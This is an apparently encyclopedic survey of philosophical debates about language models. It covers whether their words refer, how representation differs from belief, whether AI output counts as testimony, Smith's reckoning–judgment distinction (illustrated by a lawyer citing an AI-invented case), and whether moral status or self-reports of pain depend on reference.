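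*What Large Language Models Know* (2024) argues that language models rest on a theory of meaning without reference, in which a word's meaning comes from the words around it. It concludes that even a model's true sentences are true by accident, and aren't knowledge, because the model isn't designed to seek or check the truth. This is too strong. A model that names the right capital for nearly every country isn't succeeding by accident, since its training text came from people who knew the capitals. The criticism is more convincing for a single sentence about an obscure subject, where a model may produce a real name and an invented one by the same process.

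Anyone who accepts Cappelen and Dever's argument can also reverse the argument from reference. If a model believes that Paris is the capital of France, and beliefs are about things, then the model has a state that is about Paris. The choice between the two directions depends on whether it is more certain that the model knows the capital of France or that none of its states is about anything, and neither claim is certain enough to refute the other.

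*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the more modest view that models can have mental states that differ from ours. We already say that a dog believes its ball is under the sofa without assuming its belief is just like a person's. On this view, we can say that a chatbot has beliefs and still deny that it understands a fever the way a nurse does.

### True output, representation and belief

If a chatbot in Reyes's hospital prints "Ana Reyes has a fever", people may make three different claims about it, and each needs its own evidence.

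They may say that the sentence is true, but its truth depends on what the words mean in English, whom the name refers to and whether she has a fever. A printed label could be true in the same way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Grindrod's proposal, based on Ruth Millikan's theory, that a model's words are about the world because the model exploits a mapping between its internal states and the world. The paper points out that even if this is right, it doesn't show that the model exploits the mapping intentionally, so it can't justify ascribing mental properties to the model.

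They may also say that the chatbot represents that Reyes has a fever. This requires an internal state that carries the information, guides what the chatbot does and can be wrong. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes a way to test whether a mistake comes from such a state. If a model writes "the key to the cabinets are", researchers can check whether its internal state marks the subject as plural, and then change the state to singular. If the model now writes "is", it had probably misrepresented the subject.

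Finally, people may say that the chatbot believes or understands that Reyes has a fever. A system can represent something without believing it, for example when it writes a story in which Reyes is well. A belief normally affects many things a system does, so if the chatbot believed Reyes had a fever, we would expect it to advise against sending her home and to stop claiming that the ward has no feverish patients. Understanding arguably requires more, including some grasp of what a fever is and why it matters.

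The main positions permit different combinations of these claims:

| Position | The output is true | The system represents that *p* | The system believes or understands that *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | Yes, as people read it | Only as people interpret it | No, if it merely runs a program |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No, because it has no meaning | Left open | It lacks the attitudes that would give its words meaning |
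| Mandelkern and Linzen | Yes, if the model continues the words' history | Left open | Left open |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Yes | Yes, if training selected a state for carrying that information | Not claimed |
| Dennett and interpretationists | Yes | Yes, as part of the best interpretation | Yes, if the interpretation predicts well enough |
| Cappelen and Dever | Yes | Yes, since it has beliefs | Yes |
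| Smith | Yes | Yes | No understanding in present systems, though a thinner kind of belief may be possible |

### The testimony gap

People learn much of what they know by believing what others tell them. If a machine isn't committed to what it says, perhaps nobody should believe it in that way. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) defend this conclusion with an argument from the philosopher Robert Brandom. In his view, someone who asserts that a thing is made of copper is committed to its conducting electricity and not being aluminium, and must give reasons for the claim if challenged. Understanding an assertion also involves knowing how to act on it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, with no thought of grabbing a toy and running, doesn't grasp what her words commit her to.

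Sparrow and Flenady's argument goes as follows:

1. To assert something is to take responsibility for justifying it.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for anything they do.
3. So machines cannot assert anything.
4. Testimony consists of assertions, so a machine's output is not testimony.

They note that most writers on the ethics of AI already accept the second step. Their own reason for accepting it is that responsibility makes sense only where remorse and punishment do, and we could never tell whether something that looked like a filing cabinet felt remorse. But they say the argument also works for anyone who has other reasons for denying machines responsibility.

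Brandom describes a parrot that has learned to squawk "that is red" whenever it sees something red. We can infer from the squawk that something red is there, as we could from a light meter, but the parrot has not made a claim that it could defend. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like this, and can justify a belief only if a person vouches for them. That person may have no way to check them. For instance, soldiers might routinely attack whatever targets a machine lists. Even if the machine never fires a weapon, somebody has to answer for the claim that each target is legitimate.

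In a footnote, Sparrow and Flenady remark that ChatGPT can report that a red thing isn't green but can't stop at a red light. That contrast is weaker for AI agents, which can act on what they write. Their argument now depends mainly on the claim that machines cannot be responsible.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) is about AI systems' reports of their inner states, but it contains a reply. It argues that people who use AI outputs to form beliefs and make decisions already give those outputs some weight as evidence, so they should evaluate them consistently. It adds that when people treat an output as something they can challenge and expect the system to retract, they apply the norms of assertion to it. But a nurse relies on a thermometer without treating its reading as testimony. Reliance shows that an output is evidence, which Brandom grants even of the parrot. Challenging an output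 comes closer to treating it as testimony, though a system can withdraw a sentence without being answerable for having produced it.

Sparrow and Flenady go too far when they say that AI outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a person vouches for them. If a nurse has checked a program's readings a thousand times and found ten errors, she has good evidence that its next reading is right. They would say that she vouches for the reading herself by relying on it. That seems fair, but the reading was already evidence before she relied on it, so what is missing without her is someone to answer for it if it is wrong. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) similarly argues that a system that can't assert may still transmit knowledge in another way. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, discuss "quasi-testimony", the idea that devices can assert or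 testify under some conditions without being just like people.

A model's training text does contain human testimony, including the page about Ida Corran. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model learns from testimony without gaining the standing of a witness, and that this history supports its output only if corrections survive training. Suppose 20 websites copy the claim that Corran kept the light for eighteen years, and the original page is later corrected to say sixteen. A model may learn eighteen because it appears most often, without retaining which page was the source.

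Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, draws the stronger conclusion that a system can't understand its words at all unless it is answerable for them. He holds that understanding a word means following rules for drawing inferences with it. Behaving regularly isn't enough to follow a rule, because others must also be able to correct and sanction mistakes. He denies that understanding requires any special feeling, but he also thinks we can't hold today's machines to account because they can't appreciate punishment or reward. This makes feeling a condition of understanding after all. If sanctions are meant to help a speaker learn from mistakes, as he also suggests, it isn't obvious that they have to be painful.

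### Relying on reckoning where judgment is needed

Smith's advice about using AI follows from his distinction between reckoning and judgment. In a passage that Mitchell quotes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, he said he was terrified that "we will rely on reckoning systems in situations that require genuine judgment", and that people would be so impressed by reckoning that they would start to expect only reckoning from human thought. He wanted a clear account of which tasks to give to people, to machines or to the two together, and didn't recommend avoiding reckoning systems.

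*Denotation Without Answerability* describes an example that fits Smith's warning, though it isn't his own. A lawyer named Lee cited "Matter of Bourguignon", a case an AI system had invented, in a court brief. The citation looked like any other, so it took up the court's time before anyone established that the decision didn't exist. Lee was supposed to find the decision, read it and confirm what it held. The court could hold her responsible because she had put the claim forward, and she could lose her right to practise law.

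A program connected to a database of cases could have caught this mistake, and according to the essay, newer tools would. Checking whether a case exists is a task for reckoning. But a lawyer must also decide whether a real case supports her client, whether the facts differ in a way that matters, and whether she can honestly put the argument to a court. Better software may take over more of this work, and Smith's warning doesn't establish how much. The warning does give people a reason to ask, for each task, what happens when a situation doesn't fit the system's categories, and who will notice.

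The warning applies whether or not the system refers to things outside itself. It could refer to a real case and summarise it correctly but still give bad advice about whether to rely on that case.

### Whether interests depend on reference

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, and many philosophers think this requires having interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. One might argue that a system that can't refer has no interests, because an interest is always an interest in something.

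Interests most plausibly depend on reference and representation when they come from desires. Someone who wants her daughter to recover has a desire about a particular person, and a system with no states about anything could have no such desire. So if well-being consists in getting what one wants, reference and representation bear on it. Views that attribute beliefs and desires to language agents may therefore have moral consequences. Cappelen and Dever say their conclusion has "massive moral, social and political implications", but leave most of these for later work.

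A being can feel pain without being able to refer to anything. A newborn baby in pain has an interest in its stopping, although she can't refer to the pain, her own body or anything else. A man who has lost a leg may feel pain in the missing foot. Even if pain represents damage to a part of the body, as some philosophers hold, there is no foot for his pain to refer to, yet it hurts and is bad for him. So whether a machine's words and states refer to anything does not settle whether it feels anything. A hospital record, for example, is about a patient but feels nothing. Cappelen and Dever defend the view that language models have beliefs, but they do not address consciousness.

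Smith's claim that nothing matters to current systems bears on moral status much more directly than his remarks on reference do. If he was right, nothing can be good or bad for such a system from its own point of view. But that conclusion depends on the claim that the system doesn't care, which his argument about the USB stick doesn't support.

Reference does matter when we treat what an AI system says as evidence about it. If a chatbot writes "I am in pain", people will want to know whether the sentence reports a state of the chatbot or repeats what human beings write. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, sets two conditions for treating such a sentence as evidence: it must refer to the state it seems to report, and that state must help cause it. Šekrst finds that reports from models trained only to predict text fail the first condition. When asked for a diary, for example, models often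 describe a human life, with breakfast and a bus ride, so the "I" doesn't seem to refer to the model. After further training, models describe themselves as AI systems, but their reports still change with how someone asks and don't depend on their internal states. Such reports are poor evidence about whether a chatbot is in pain, and so are denials produced in the same way.
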